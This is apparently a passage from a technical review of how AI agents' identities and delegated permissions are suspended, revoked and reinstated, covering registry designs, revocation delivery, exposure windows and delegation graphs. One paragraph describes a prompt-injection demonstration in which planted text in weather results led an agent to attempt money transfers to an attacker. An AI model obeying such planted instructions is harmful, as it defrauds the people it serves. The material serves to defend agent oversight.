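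Hood lets an agent end a contract it has negotiated with a service, but in production the agent can't retire its own identifier. An operator with the "inspect:all" permission can also end the contract. That permission sounds like read-only access, so a firm might grant it to an auditor without realising that the auditor can then cut agents off from services they use.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) makes the agent the only party that can retire its identity. The agent signs an irreversible request with an active key, and no registrar, registry operator or governing body has an equivalent command. Proof of ownership can't replace a missing key. Drake treats the registry as a permanent record of which agent is which, and leaves decisions about trust to the services that deal with the agent.

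This protects an agent from a corrupt registrar. But an agent under an attacker's control won't sign its own retirement, and its owner can't have the registry retire it without a working key. The owner has to switch off the machine or persuade each service to refuse the agent. The attacker could also use the agent's key to retire the identity permanently.

Drake defends against such an attack with an optional lock called a sponsor hold. While it is on, the registry rejects retirement, key changes and transfers to another registrar unless the agent's current registrar has released that type of operation. The agent must still sign the request, so the registrar can't make these changes itself. The hold protects only the record, and the agent keeps working while it is on.

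Drake's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and Drake runs a registrar that is testing the system. The test registry so far handles only commands for creating and checking identities, so nobody has shown that retirement or holds work there.

### A service's refusal

A relying party can stop serving an agent without permission from the registrar or the owner. Clawdentity separates this local block from revocation. The operator of a receiving service removes the agent from the service's list of trusted callers, and the block takes effect there immediately. The agent remains valid everywhere else, and the operator cannot revoke it globally. The error codes for the two differ, so an owner can tell whether its agent has been revoked or only blocked by one service.

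The documentation recommends blocking the agent locally first, then asking the owner to revoke it. A local block is the quickest remedy for the defrauded supplier, but it does not protect the next supplier unless the first one shares its evidence.

A service may be able to refuse an agent even when the user has authorized it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop through customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

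When enough services refuse an agent's credentials, the effect can be as wide as a revocation. In 2011 intruders issued fraudulent certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. DigiNotar had no record of some of them and couldn't reliably revoke them, so browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates altogether. Its honest customers' certificates stopped working too. A shared blocklist of agents could do similar harm if its operator made mistakes and offered no appeal.

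### Several suspensions at once

Reinstating a suspended agent restores its access to money and data, so reinstatement should have separate controls from suspension. Hood's genesis_issuer mode has none, because the same registrar key can suspend and reinstate. Hood's protocol also does not count separate holds, so a compliance team could reinstate an agent that a fraud team still wants suspended.

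Domain names have a better rule. A registrar, which sells domains, can take one offline by setting a status called clientHold, and the registry, which runs the whole domain ending, can do so by setting serverHold. Under RFC 5731, the IETF's adopted standard, the domain stays offline while either status remains. The registrar can't remove the registry's hold, although the registry may override the registrar's. For example, if a registry takes a domain offline under a court order, the registrar can't put it back online just because the customer has paid an overdue bill.

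Payment cards are a closer example to an agent's credentials. Mastercard's tokenisation service replaces card numbers with tokens and lists who suspended a token in a field named "suspendedBy", which can include the card's issuer, the cardholder, and the wallet or merchant that requested the token. Mastercard's programme for purchases by AI agents builds on the same technology.

An agent registrar could keep a similar list of holds, with a reason and review date for each, and let the agent work only when the list is empty. Only the party that placed a hold could lift it. This suits a fraud team, which knows what it was investigating, and limits the damage from a stolen account, since the thief could lift only that party's hold. The power to lift a hold should belong to a role rather than a named employee, so that the hold can still be lifted if that employee leaves. If an automated monitor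 placed the hold, a person should lift it.

An agent can become unreliable if too many parties have the power to suspend it. Suppose six parties can each suspend the purchasing agent, and each has a mistaken hold in place on 5 percent of days. If the mistakes are independent, the agent is wrongly out of service on about 26 percent of days (1 − 0.95⁶). Some of the parties will also disappear, so in Drake, sponsor holds lapse if the agent no longer has a registrar. The registrar must also publish a maximum time for releasing a hold and can't make releasing it harder than placing it, so it can't use the hold to trap a customer.

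### Making suspension easy and reinstatement hard

There is a good argument for letting many people suspend a suspect agent quickly but only a few reinstate it. A wrongful suspension causes some delay, whereas a hijacked agent can empty an account in minutes. Reinstatement is rarely as urgent, so there is usually time for a second person to check.

Let *H* be the harm a hijacked agent would do if nobody stopped it and *C* the cost of suspending a healthy one. Suspension has the lower expected loss when the probability that the agent has been hijacked exceeds *C* / (*H* + *C*). With invented figures of $50,000 for the harm and $2,000 for a day's lost purchasing, the threshold is about 4 percent, so even a weak warning would justify a one-day suspension.

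Such a low threshold is easy to abuse. A rival bidder who wanted the purchasing agent offline during an auction would only have to make a false report look slightly credible. Slow reinstatement makes the abuse more damaging. If a review takes five days, a wrongful suspension costs $10,000 and the threshold rises to about 17 percent. Suspending an agent should therefore require stronger evidence when reinstating it is harder.

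Attackers can also manipulate automatic suspension. Under Fernandez's protocol, three refused requests within ten minutes trigger a temporary lockout. In a demonstration, Fernandez planted instructions in the results of a weather lookup, telling an agent to transfer money to an attacker. The agent tried twice, and the gateway refused both times. The gateway then refused a legitimate $50 transfer, because the test treated every transfer as restricted, and this third refusal locked the agent out for five minutes. The protocol prevented the theft, but the planted text caused two of the three refusals needed to suspend the agent. If ending the lockout had required a manual review, this would have been an easy way to disable a competitor's agent.

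The Uniform Rapid Suspension system, which handles trademark complaints about many newer domain endings, shows one way to limit abuse by outsiders. After a complaint, the registry quickly locks the domain against transfer, but the website stays up until an examiner rules. A complainant who files two abusive complaints loses access to the system for a year.

Insiders and outsiders should have different powers over an agent. The firm's own staff should be able to suspend the purchasing agent at once, and two people should have to agree before it is reinstated. An outsider's report should lead to a fast review. The registrar should suspend the agent before that review only if the report includes evidence the registrar can check immediately, such as a message signed with the agent's leaked key.

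### Regulators and courts

Regulators and courts generally use their legal authority to order a person or company to act, so they don't need a key. Neither Hood nor Drake gives them a command of their own. An attacker therefore has no government key to steal, but an order takes effect only when its recipient carries it out.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2,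 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

Article 26 would cover an agent that the firm used to screen job applicants, but not the purchasing agent, because buying parts isn't on the list. The duty concerns use of the system, so revoking a certificate wouldn't satisfy it if the agent could keep working with tokens it already had. Article 26 sets no test for when a deployer may resume use.

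Under the Act, a national market surveillance authority can require the company responsible for a risky system to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it if the authority finds that the system breaks the rules. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system.

The General Data Protection Regulation already lets data protection authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The authority then published the changes it wanted, and the service returned in late April after OpenAI had made enough of them. Publishing the conditions for reinstatement is good practice for anyone who suspends an agent.

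How precisely a court can target an agent depends on the registry's design. Under Hood's rules, a court could order a registrar to suspend one agent identifier. Drake acknowledges that a court could have a registrar's accreditation removed, but this would interrupt service for every agent the registrar sponsors, and those agents could move to other registrars. To stop a single agent in Drake's system, the court would have to order its owner to switch it off. If the owner is anonymous or abroad, the court can only order individual services to refuse the agent.

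## How a status change reaches the services that must enforce it

When the registrar suspended the purchasing agent's identifier on Thursday night, it changed an entry in its own records. The payment gateway, which runs on another company's network, would keep accepting the agent's token until the token expired or the gateway received notice of the suspension.

To learn of a status change sooner, the gateway needs a live status check or a recent enough signed status statement, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal. How recent depends partly on the transaction's risk, so a payment could require more recent evidence than a price lookup.

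An issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, answer queries about them, issue short-lived tokens, or send notices to the gateways. With any of these, the number of calls a revoked agent can still make is roughly its calling rate multiplied by the delay between revocation and enforcement. The examples below assume that the purchasing agent makes two calls a second.

### Published lists

A gateway that relies on a signed revocation list downloads a copy and checks it for the agent before accepting a call. Because the gateway doesn't contact the issuer on every call, a short outage at the issuer does no harm, and the issuer doesn't learn which services the agent uses.

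The delay depends on how long a gateway may rely on its copy of the revocation list. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) sets the limit at 15 minutes for low-risk requests. This individual Internet-Draft is separate from Fane's protocol of nearly the same name. If the registry publishes a list at 9:00 and revokes the agent at 9:01, a gateway can keep accepting the agent until 9:15. In the worst case, when the revocation comes just after a list is published, the agent can make 1,800 more calls.

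Singla has the registry distribute the list through a content delivery network, a set of servers that hold copies close to users. A faulty server could keep sending out an old copy, but it couldn't forge a new one. Gateways must reject the old copy when it expires after 15 minutes. If a gateway can't get a fresh list by then, it must refuse the request.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a faster variant, built as a research prototype for agents that change cloud infrastructure. It replaces the list with a single number. Each approval for an action carries the number that was current when it was signed. To revoke approvals, the operator raises the number, and the broker, which acts as the gateway, rejects every approval with a lower number. The broker fetched the number every five seconds. The longest delay before it rejected all older approvals was 5.2 seconds and the mean was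 2.6, about as expected if revocations fall at random within the five-second cycle.

Raising the number also cancels the approvals of agents that nobody suspects, and frequent polling is a burden in a large deployment. For example, 5,000 brokers polling every five seconds would send the central service 1,000 requests a second. The five-second figure also covers only approvals that the broker has not yet acted on. On Amazon's cloud, the broker exchanges each approval for a temporary credential that lasts at least 15 minutes, and raising the number doesn't cancel credentials already issued. The prototype restricts each credential to the approved task, which limits what a leaked one could do.

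### Live queries

A gateway can instead check the agent's status with the issuer on every call, as the database gateway does in the purchasing example. Singla requires this for sensitive operations and forbids gateways from storing the results.

Even a live answer can be out of date if the registry runs on several servers. Singla allows 45 seconds for a change to reach all the copies of a registry, so a gateway that queries a slow copy could find a revoked agent still listed as active. An agent making two calls a second could make up to 90 calls in that time. An operator that wants an immediate stop should send queries about high-value actions to the server that recorded the revocation.

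Querying the revocation service on every call often adds little time. In the *Sovereign Execution Broker* tests, which ran on a private network, checking a stored status took 0.03 milliseconds and querying the revocation service took 2.4. A query across the internet would take longer, but a language model often takes seconds to choose its next action. The bigger drawback is that each call depends on the issuer's server.

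Reusing answers reduces that dependence but lengthens the delay. With a five-minute cache, a gateway that checked the agent's status just before the revocation will accept the agent for another five minutes, or 600 calls.

### Tokens that expire

With short-lived tokens, the issuer only has to refuse the agent's next renewal and doesn't need to notify the gateways. A self-contained token keeps working until it expires, so one with ten minutes left allows up to 1,200 more calls. If the agent renews each ten-minute token only when it expires, and the revocation comes at a random moment, the average is 600.

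*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests token lifetimes of about five minutes and notes that each renewal adds delay. With a shorter lifetime, a revoked token stops working sooner, but agents must renew more often. An agent that uses 60 services, with a one-minute token for each, would have to renew a token every second on average. If the token server went down, the agent would lose access to all 60 services within a minute.

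Expiry also relies on the gateway's clock. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for self-contained tokens, lets a gateway accept a token after it expires, usually by no more than a few minutes, to allow for differences between clocks. A three-minute allowance is harmless for a token that lasts a day, but it lets a one-minute token work for four minutes.

### Pushed notices

The issuer can push a notice to the services as soon as the status changes. The main adopted standards for this come from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for digital identity. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how organisations exchange signed security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines particular events, such as the revocation of a session, and includes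 "robotic users" among the subjects of those events. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025.

A contributor to the OpenID Foundation's public issue tracker, *openid/sharedsignals* (2025), described how events are delivered. Someone reports an event to the transmitter, which queues it for each subscribed receiver and then either sends it or waits for the receiver to collect it. If a subscription is paused, events should wait in the queue. If it is disabled, the transmitter neither queues nor sends them. Another contributor pointed out that storing events costs money, so some transmitters may not keep undelivered ones. A gateway that reconnects after an outage may therefore never receive a revocation issued during the outage.

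A gateway may not notice that its connection has failed, because it also receives nothing when no agent's status has changed. OpenID Foundation's *caep-interop* (2026) requires transmitters to send a test event whenever an authorised receiver asks for one. A gateway that asks every minute will notice a dead connection fairly soon. But a successful test shows only that the connection works now, so after any gap the gateway should look up the status of every agent it serves. Buyers should check which uses a product supports, because the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require support for all the uses it describes.

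Singla's draft includes an optional push service, in which the registry must begin sending a notice within five seconds of a revocation. If delivery fails, the registry retries after one, two and four seconds, and it marks the subscription as degraded after three failures in a row. If each attempt takes the full five seconds to time out, this happens about 23 seconds after the revocation. The gateway must then go back to lists or live queries, although a gateway that is cut off won't detect the failure unless it checks its subscription. Push therefore reduces the usual delay to seconds, but the guaranteed limit for a low-risk request is still the list's 15 minutes.

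In Hood's protocol, the registrar records the revocation in a public log and then sends a NOTIFY message to every component that has an open session with the agent. The message contains the agent identifier, the certificate's serial number, the reason for the revocation and the time it takes effect. Each component must end its sessions with the agent before it processes another request on them. Hood's target for the whole sequence is 30 seconds, during which an agent making two calls a second could make 60 calls.

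Thirty seconds is a goal, and Hood reports no measurements. The listed steps include no acknowledgement from the gateways and no retry. They also leave out any gateway that has no open session with the agent when the registrar sends the message. If the agent connects to such a gateway a minute later, its certificate will still look valid unless the gateway checks the certificate's status then.

A security tool can also push a status change to the token server. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would ask the server to cancel all of a user's tokens. The server must cancel the refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens, and must make the user sign in again. Cancelling access tokens already in use is optional, because a server often has no way to recall a self-contained token. The server's success code therefore means only that revocation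 has begun. The server may send a second notice when it has finished, but doesn't have to. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

Reinstatements have to travel by the same routes as revocations, and notices can arrive out of order. Suppose the registrar reinstates the purchasing agent on Monday and revokes it on Tuesday, but Monday's notice reaches one gateway on Wednesday, after the revocation. A gateway that applies whichever notice arrived last would let the agent back in. If the registrar numbers the changes in order, the gateway can prevent this by ignoring any notice with a lower number than the last one it applied.

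### The exposure window in calls

| How the gateway finds out | Longest delay | Further calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list, valid for 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Self-contained token with ten minutes left | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Live query, with answers reused for five minutes | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Push that meets a 30-second target | 30 seconds | 60 |
| Token limited to 50 uses | 25 seconds at this rate | 50 |
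| Status fetched every five seconds | About 5 seconds | About 10 |
| Live query on every call | One exchange of messages | The call in progress |

These figures assume that the method works. Combining methods limits the damage when one fails. If a token expires after ten minutes and a push notice arrives in 30 seconds, the agent can normally make 60 more calls. If the notice is lost, the agent can make up to 1,200 before the token expires.

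Unlike the other methods, a use limit counts calls instead of time. The token is good for 50 calls, after which the agent must request another, and the token server refuses if someone has revoked the agent. A faster agent only reaches the limit sooner. At 100 calls a second, a revoked agent could make 60,000 more calls with the ten-minute token and 3,000 with the 30-second push, but at most 50 with the limited token.

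A token with a use limit also needs an expiry time, because an agent that makes one call an hour could keep using a 50-use token for two days. The count must be stored where the agent can't alter it. If eight gateways accept the same token and each keeps its own count, the agent can make 400 calls. A shared count fixes this, but then every call requires a message to the server that keeps it, which removes much of the advantage over a live query.

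Some calls can do more harm than others. Fifty payments at the purchasing agent's $5,000 limit add up to $250,000, so the firm might set the call limit at 50 for price lookups and at one or two for payments.

### Simulations of time limits and use limits

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares use limits with three other methods in a simulation. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, borrowed the idea from computer processors, where several cores keep copies of the same data and must detect when a copy is out of date. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that the issuer may since have changed. Parakhin ran each configuration ten times, measuring time in abstract steps called ticks.

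In one scenario, a single agent updated sales records at 100 operations per tick, and its permission was revoked at the start. A token that lasted 60 ticks allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, a check every 23 ticks allowed 2,400, a pushed revocation that took five ticks to arrive allowed 500, and a 50-use limit allowed 50. The scenario had no randomness, so all ten runs gave identical results, which confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems. The calculation for periodic checks also assumed a network delay of one tick, although the scenario set it at five. With five, the formula gives a maximum of 2,800, not the 2,400 that Parakhin reports as an exact match.

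The use limit worked less well in a banking scenario, where ten agents in a three-level delegation chain acted at random and much more slowly.

| Method | Mean unauthorised operations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| 120-tick token | 29.9 | 2.6 |
| 60-use limit | 32.3 | 13.0 |
| Check every 40 ticks | 35.3 | 2.9 |

These agents were slow to use up their 60 operations, and each permission had its own limit, so the totals added up across the chain. The set-up probably helped the timed token too, because the revocation came at tick 100, when the 120-tick tokens appear to have had only 20 ticks left.

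In the last scenario, a monitor revoked agents that suddenly became much more active. Parakhin emphasises that the use limit cut unauthorised operations 184-fold, from 2,951 to 16. But the token it was compared with had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so it never expired. A check every ten ticks allowed about 11 unauthorised operations, fewer than the use limit, while pushed revocation allowed 108.

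Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The formulas support some kind of limit on the number of uses for very fast agents, but the simulations, which had at most ten agents and no network failures, don't show that 50 uses, or any other number, is right for a real service. Parakhin also acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. The overhead is modest at 50 uses, where 2 percent of operations require a renewal, and rises to 10 percent at ten uses.

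### Why a delivery receipt isn't proof

All of these calculations assume that a notice, once delivered, stops the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested that assumption. In a large organisation, a revocation often goes first to a receiver, a server that passes it on to several gateways. The receiver can accept the notice and then fail to pass it on. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

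| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending server has stored a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on a fixed list has begun refusing the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through those gateways during a fixed period |

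Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between help show where a notice got stuck.

They argue that C3 is not enough by comparing two cases with identical records up to C3. In the first, the receiver passes the notice to every gateway and they all refuse the agent. In the second, the link to one gateway is down, and the agent uses that gateway to delete a file. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 has to give the same verdict in both cases, even though the change is complete only in the first. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from the gateways and from the systems behind them, or some further guarantee, such as gateways that stop accepting calls when they lose contact.

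Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 cloud servers. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, sent CAEP revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The gateways controlled access to a file store and a database. After each revocation, they sent 225 calls that would create a file or a database row if a gateway let them through, then inspected the file store and database directly.

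When all the links worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it, so Keycloak had no sign that delivery had failed. Its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. The other receiver's gateways refused the remaining 113. Once the researchers removed the rule, the notice reached the blocked gateways, and all the gateways refused every call again. The researchers repeated the sequence 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of servers, with the same counts each time.

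The proportion was almost exactly half because the blocked receiver was responsible for half the gateways in the test, so it does not show how often such faults happen. Keycloak did not cause the fault, which occurred downstream of the steps it handles.

Those calls were scripted, but in a further test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, chose its own actions in ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked the agent's authority after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with the revocation notice delivered and twice with it stored but not passed on.

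| | Notice enforced | Notice stored only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes that took effect | 0 | 145 |

When a gateway refused the agent, it mostly gave up after a call or two, so the number of calls in the other column is a poor guide to how many an enforced revocation would block. The agent was also not very capable. It completed the task correctly in only four of 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A stronger agent might do more damage with leftover access or try harder to get around a refusal.

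The other limits are mostly about breadth. The large test used one cloud region, one kind of fault and an experimental feature of Keycloak, and the researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. A smaller test with different policy software gave the same result. The completion verdict covers only the gateways on the list and the period of observation, so a gateway missing from the list can still let the agent in. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that stopping new calls doesn't necessarily stop work that a service has already accepted.

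Regardless of how common the fault is, a security dashboard that shows "revoked" when a receiver acknowledges a notice can be wrong, and the people who rely on it won't know. The firm should keep a list of every gateway the purchasing agent can use and require a receipt from each. It could also occasionally revoke a harmless test agent and try its old token at every gateway.

A second delivery route may not help unless something triggers it. In one of the Liu tests, a receiver collected a notice by polling. But once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed notice, the sender no longer holds it for delivery, so polling that sender won't retrieve it. To make recovery possible, the sender would have to keep the notice until the gateways confirmed enforcement, or the gateways would need an independent log to check.

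Liu and colleagues also modelled ten delivery methods across 1,000 gateways. One method, push with repair, sends notices to the gateways and lets them recover missed ones from one another or from a shared log. When notices to 20 percent of the gateways were blocked, this method let through 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling a log. At 50 percent blocking, it still let through only 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. The models were simplified, so this ranking is less reliable than the results of the tests on real servers.

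### When the gateway can't find out

Sooner or later, a gateway will be unable to reach the issuer and its stored information will be too old to use. It can then refuse calls until contact returns (failing closed) or keep allowing them (failing open).

If a gateway fails open, an attacker who controls a hijacked agent can try to cut the gateway's link to the issuer so that the agent keeps working after revocation until the link is restored. Failing closed prevents this, but an attacker who cuts the link can then stop every healthy agent behind that gateway.

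Ordinary outages also block legitimate calls. If a status service is available 99.9 percent of the time, a gateway that fails closed and stores nothing will refuse calls for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 5,200 calls from the purchasing agent. If a task needs three such services and they fail at different times, outages will block it for more than two hours a month. In the Liu model with 20 percent blocking, live checks lost a fifth of legitimate service when they failed closed and none when they failed open.

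*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a broker that fails closed for high-stakes actions, meaning that it refuses them when it can't confirm that an agent's credentials are still valid. In a simulated loss of connection to the revocation service, the broker refused all 1,000 test requests once its five-second cache had expired. The paper acknowledges that the broker is a single point of failure and lets an authorised person sign an override in an emergency. The override uses separate credentials that the agents can't reach, and the broker logs each use. Without such an override, staff under pressure may switch off the check.

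The broker is part of the design in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), which grades actions by how much harm they could do. The broker must refuse higher-grade actions, such as firewall changes and data exports, if it can't get the current status. Operators may let lower-risk actions continue without it, such as restarting a service that stores no data. Any stored status must expire, and the broker must record which version it used for each decision so that investigators can check whether it acted on old information. In the prototype, 95 percent of status changes reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds, but everything ran on one workstation, so the result can't be used to estimate delays between organisations.

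Grading by risk is the best general approach, and it would suit the purchasing agent. If the gateways lose contact with the issuer, the agent could keep reading prices for up to 15 minutes on its last known status, since a few hundred extra lookups would do little harm. The payment gateway should refuse payments immediately, because even a five-minute grace period would let a hijacked agent attempt 600 of them, and most suppliers can wait an hour for their money.

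A gateway that refuses an agent because it cannot reach the registry should return an error that identifies the reason. Singla's draft has separate error codes for a revoked agent and an unreachable registry. An agent that receives the second code can wait and try again, and the firm's staff know to look for a network fault before investigating the agent.

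## What happens to sub-agents when a delegation is withdrawn

Even when a gateway is notified of a withdrawal immediately, it must still determine which agents to refuse. If the agent that lost its delegation had passed authority on to sub-agents, whether to refuse them too depends on who else has authorised them.

### The purchasing agent's delegations as a graph

Take a single permission, reading the supplier database, and draw each delegation of it as an arrow from giver to receiver. The purchasing and legal departments can each grant the permission, so they are the roots, where authority begins. There are six arrows:

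- from the purchasing department to the purchasing agent
- from the purchasing agent to the sub-agent that collects quotes
- from the quote sub-agent to a freight agent, which a haulage company runs on its own systems
- from the purchasing agent to the specialist agent
- from the legal department to the specialist agent
- from the specialist agent to a translation agent, which reads foreign suppliers' records

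Suppose the purchasing agent no longer needs contracts checked and withdraws its delegation to the specialist. The simplest response is a cascade, which removes the receiving agent and everything below it. This would also stop the specialist's contract reviews for legal, even though legal still authorises it.

The opposite error can happen when the purchasing agent withdraws its delegation to the quote sub-agent. If the cascade covers only the firm's own registry, it removes the quote sub-agent but misses the freight agent, which can keep reading the database from the haulage company's systems.

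VERA, the scheme in which each organisation signs its own agents' delegations, avoids both errors. Liu and colleagues define the agents that should lose access when someone withdraws delegation *e* from graph *G* as

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents reachable from a root by following arrows, and the backslash means "without". An agent therefore loses access only if every path to it from a root used the withdrawn delegation.

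If the purchasing department withdraws its delegation to the purchasing agent, no arrows lead out of that department any more. Arrows still lead from legal to the specialist and then to the translation agent, so those two keep their access and the other three agents lose it. The table compares this rule with the two kinds of cascade.

| Delegation withdrawn | Who should lose access | Full cascade removes | Cascade inside the firm removes |
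|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to specialist | Nobody | Specialist, translation | Specialist, translation |
| Purchasing agent to quote sub-agent | Quote, freight | Quote, freight | Quote |
| Purchasing department to purchasing agent | Purchasing, quote, freight | All five agents | Purchasing, quote, specialist, translation |

In the last row, the cascade inside the firm makes both mistakes at once.

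Checking only whether an agent has any delegation left can miss agents that should lose access. Suppose the translation agent had delegated database access back to the specialist. If legal and the purchasing agent both withdrew their delegations, the specialist and the translation agent would each still hold one from the other, with no path to either department. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, solved this problem for IBM's System R, an early database whose users could grant one another access to tables, by tracing each chain of grants back to the table's creator. VERA applies much the same test to agents.

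### Two withdrawals at the same time

Suppose that legal and the purchasing agent withdraw their delegations to the specialist at the same moment, and a different server processes each withdrawal. The server processing the purchasing agent's withdrawal still counts legal's delegation as valid, and the server processing legal's withdrawal still counts the purchasing agent's. Each server therefore returns an empty list of agents that lose access. Combining the two lists leaves the specialist active with no authorisation.

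The correct calculation deletes both arrows before following any others, and it removes the specialist and the translation agent. Processing the withdrawals one at a time also works, but only if the second calculation starts from a graph without the first arrow.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 batches of two to four withdrawals on random graphs. Calculating the affected agents separately for each withdrawal and then combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of batches. The average number missed was 0.24 agents per batch, and the maximum was five.

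### How well VERA has been tested

A gateway can apply the rule only if it can trust its information about the graph, including the parts that other organisations control. A dishonest issuer could make the specialist look unauthorised by leaving legal's delegation out of the evidence. To prevent this, VERA requires the organisation that runs each agent to sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. In one test, the software rejected all 40 attempts to hide a surviving delegation. In graphs of 2,000 agents, the software took about two milliseconds to find the affected agents and just under half a second to check the signed proof. The gateway does both when a withdrawal arrives, so they don't slow down every call.

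For the main test, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, which gave 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one authoriser. They then selected 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another authoriser. VERA kept the agent active in all 320 cases, whereas a full cascade always removed it.

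They also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals. The full cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7 percent of them, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49 percent. The limited cascade missed agents in all 880 cases where the correct set of removals crossed an organisational boundary. In random graphs, the full cascade wrongly removed an average of 5.9 agents from the smallest and sparsest (100 agents) and 79.7 from the largest and densest (2,000 agents).

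These results confirm that the software follows the rule, but they are weak evidence of how often cascades cause trouble in practice. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 500 traces amount to 25 distinct cases. The researchers chose the 320 withdrawals for having a second authoriser, so a cascade was bound to fail on them. The random graphs are stress tests, and real firms may share agents much less.

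The researchers also examined 28 open-source LangGraph applications and found components with more than one incoming arrow in 31 of 47 graphs, but those arrows show which part of a program can run after another, not who granted authority to whom. Measuring the real error rate would require records of actual withdrawals from working deployments.

A firm can also avoid the problem by giving each department its own specialist. Every agent then has one authoriser, so the graph is a tree and an ordinary cascade works correctly as long as it reaches other organisations. But the firm has more agents to run and keep track of.

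### When one authorisation isn't enough

VERA's rule assumes that any one authorisation is sufficient. Suppose the specialist may sign a contract only with approval from both purchasing and legal. If purchasing withdraws, a path from legal remains, so the rule would let the specialist keep signing with only legal's approval.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* records, for each permission, every minimal set of authorisations that is enough to support it. When a delegation is withdrawn, the permission survives as long as at least one of these sets is still complete.

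| Approval needed | Sufficient sets | If purchasing withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Either department | {purchasing}, {legal} | The permission survives through legal |
| Both departments | {purchasing, legal} | The permission ends |
| Any two of purchasing, legal and finance | {purchasing, legal}, {purchasing, finance}, {legal, finance} | The permission survives through legal and finance |

The list can get long. A permission that needs any five of ten approvers has 252 sufficient sets, so in that case it would be simpler to store the number required and count the approvals that remain.

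Even if another authorisation survives, the agent shouldn't always continue its task. Suppose the specialist is exporting supplier records for purchasing when purchasing withdraws. The paper requires a new decision on whether legal's authorisation covers that export. Letting the export continue merely because legal still trusts the specialist would keep purchasing's cancelled authority in effect under legal's name. If the export is covered, the system switches the task to legal's authorisation in a single step, without changing what the task may do, and records the switch. This decision doesn't automatically extend to the translation agent. So far, the support for this scheme consists of proofs and a small set of scripted tests.

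The order of the delegations can matter too. Suppose purchasing had already authorised the specialist when the specialist authorised the translation agent on Monday. Legal then authorised the specialist on Wednesday, and purchasing withdrew its grant on Friday. Under VERA's rule, the translation agent keeps its access through legal. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, it loses access, because they treat a withdrawn grant as if it had never existed, which means the specialist had no access to pass on that Monday. Their rule is safer if legal never saw the earlier delegation, but the specialist then has to delegate again to restore the translation agent's access.

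Griffiths and Wade noticed that people who withdraw a grant can't predict who will lose access, because they can't see what others have granted. They proposed labelled grants for anyone who wants to keep control. When a labelled grant ends, any access the recipient passed on under it ends too.

### Removing a compromised agent

Suppose an attacker hijacks the specialist and only purchasing withdraws its delegation. VERA's rule then removes no agents, because legal still authorises the specialist. That result is right when one department changes its plans, but dangerous when the specialist itself is unsafe.

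The firm should instead delete the specialist from the graph, along with every arrow into and out of it. To do this, the firm has the registrar suspend or revoke the specialist's identifier, and cancels the specialist's tokens. The translation agent also loses its access, because its only path ran through the specialist. Liu and colleagues accept that this broader revocation is appropriate for a compromised key.

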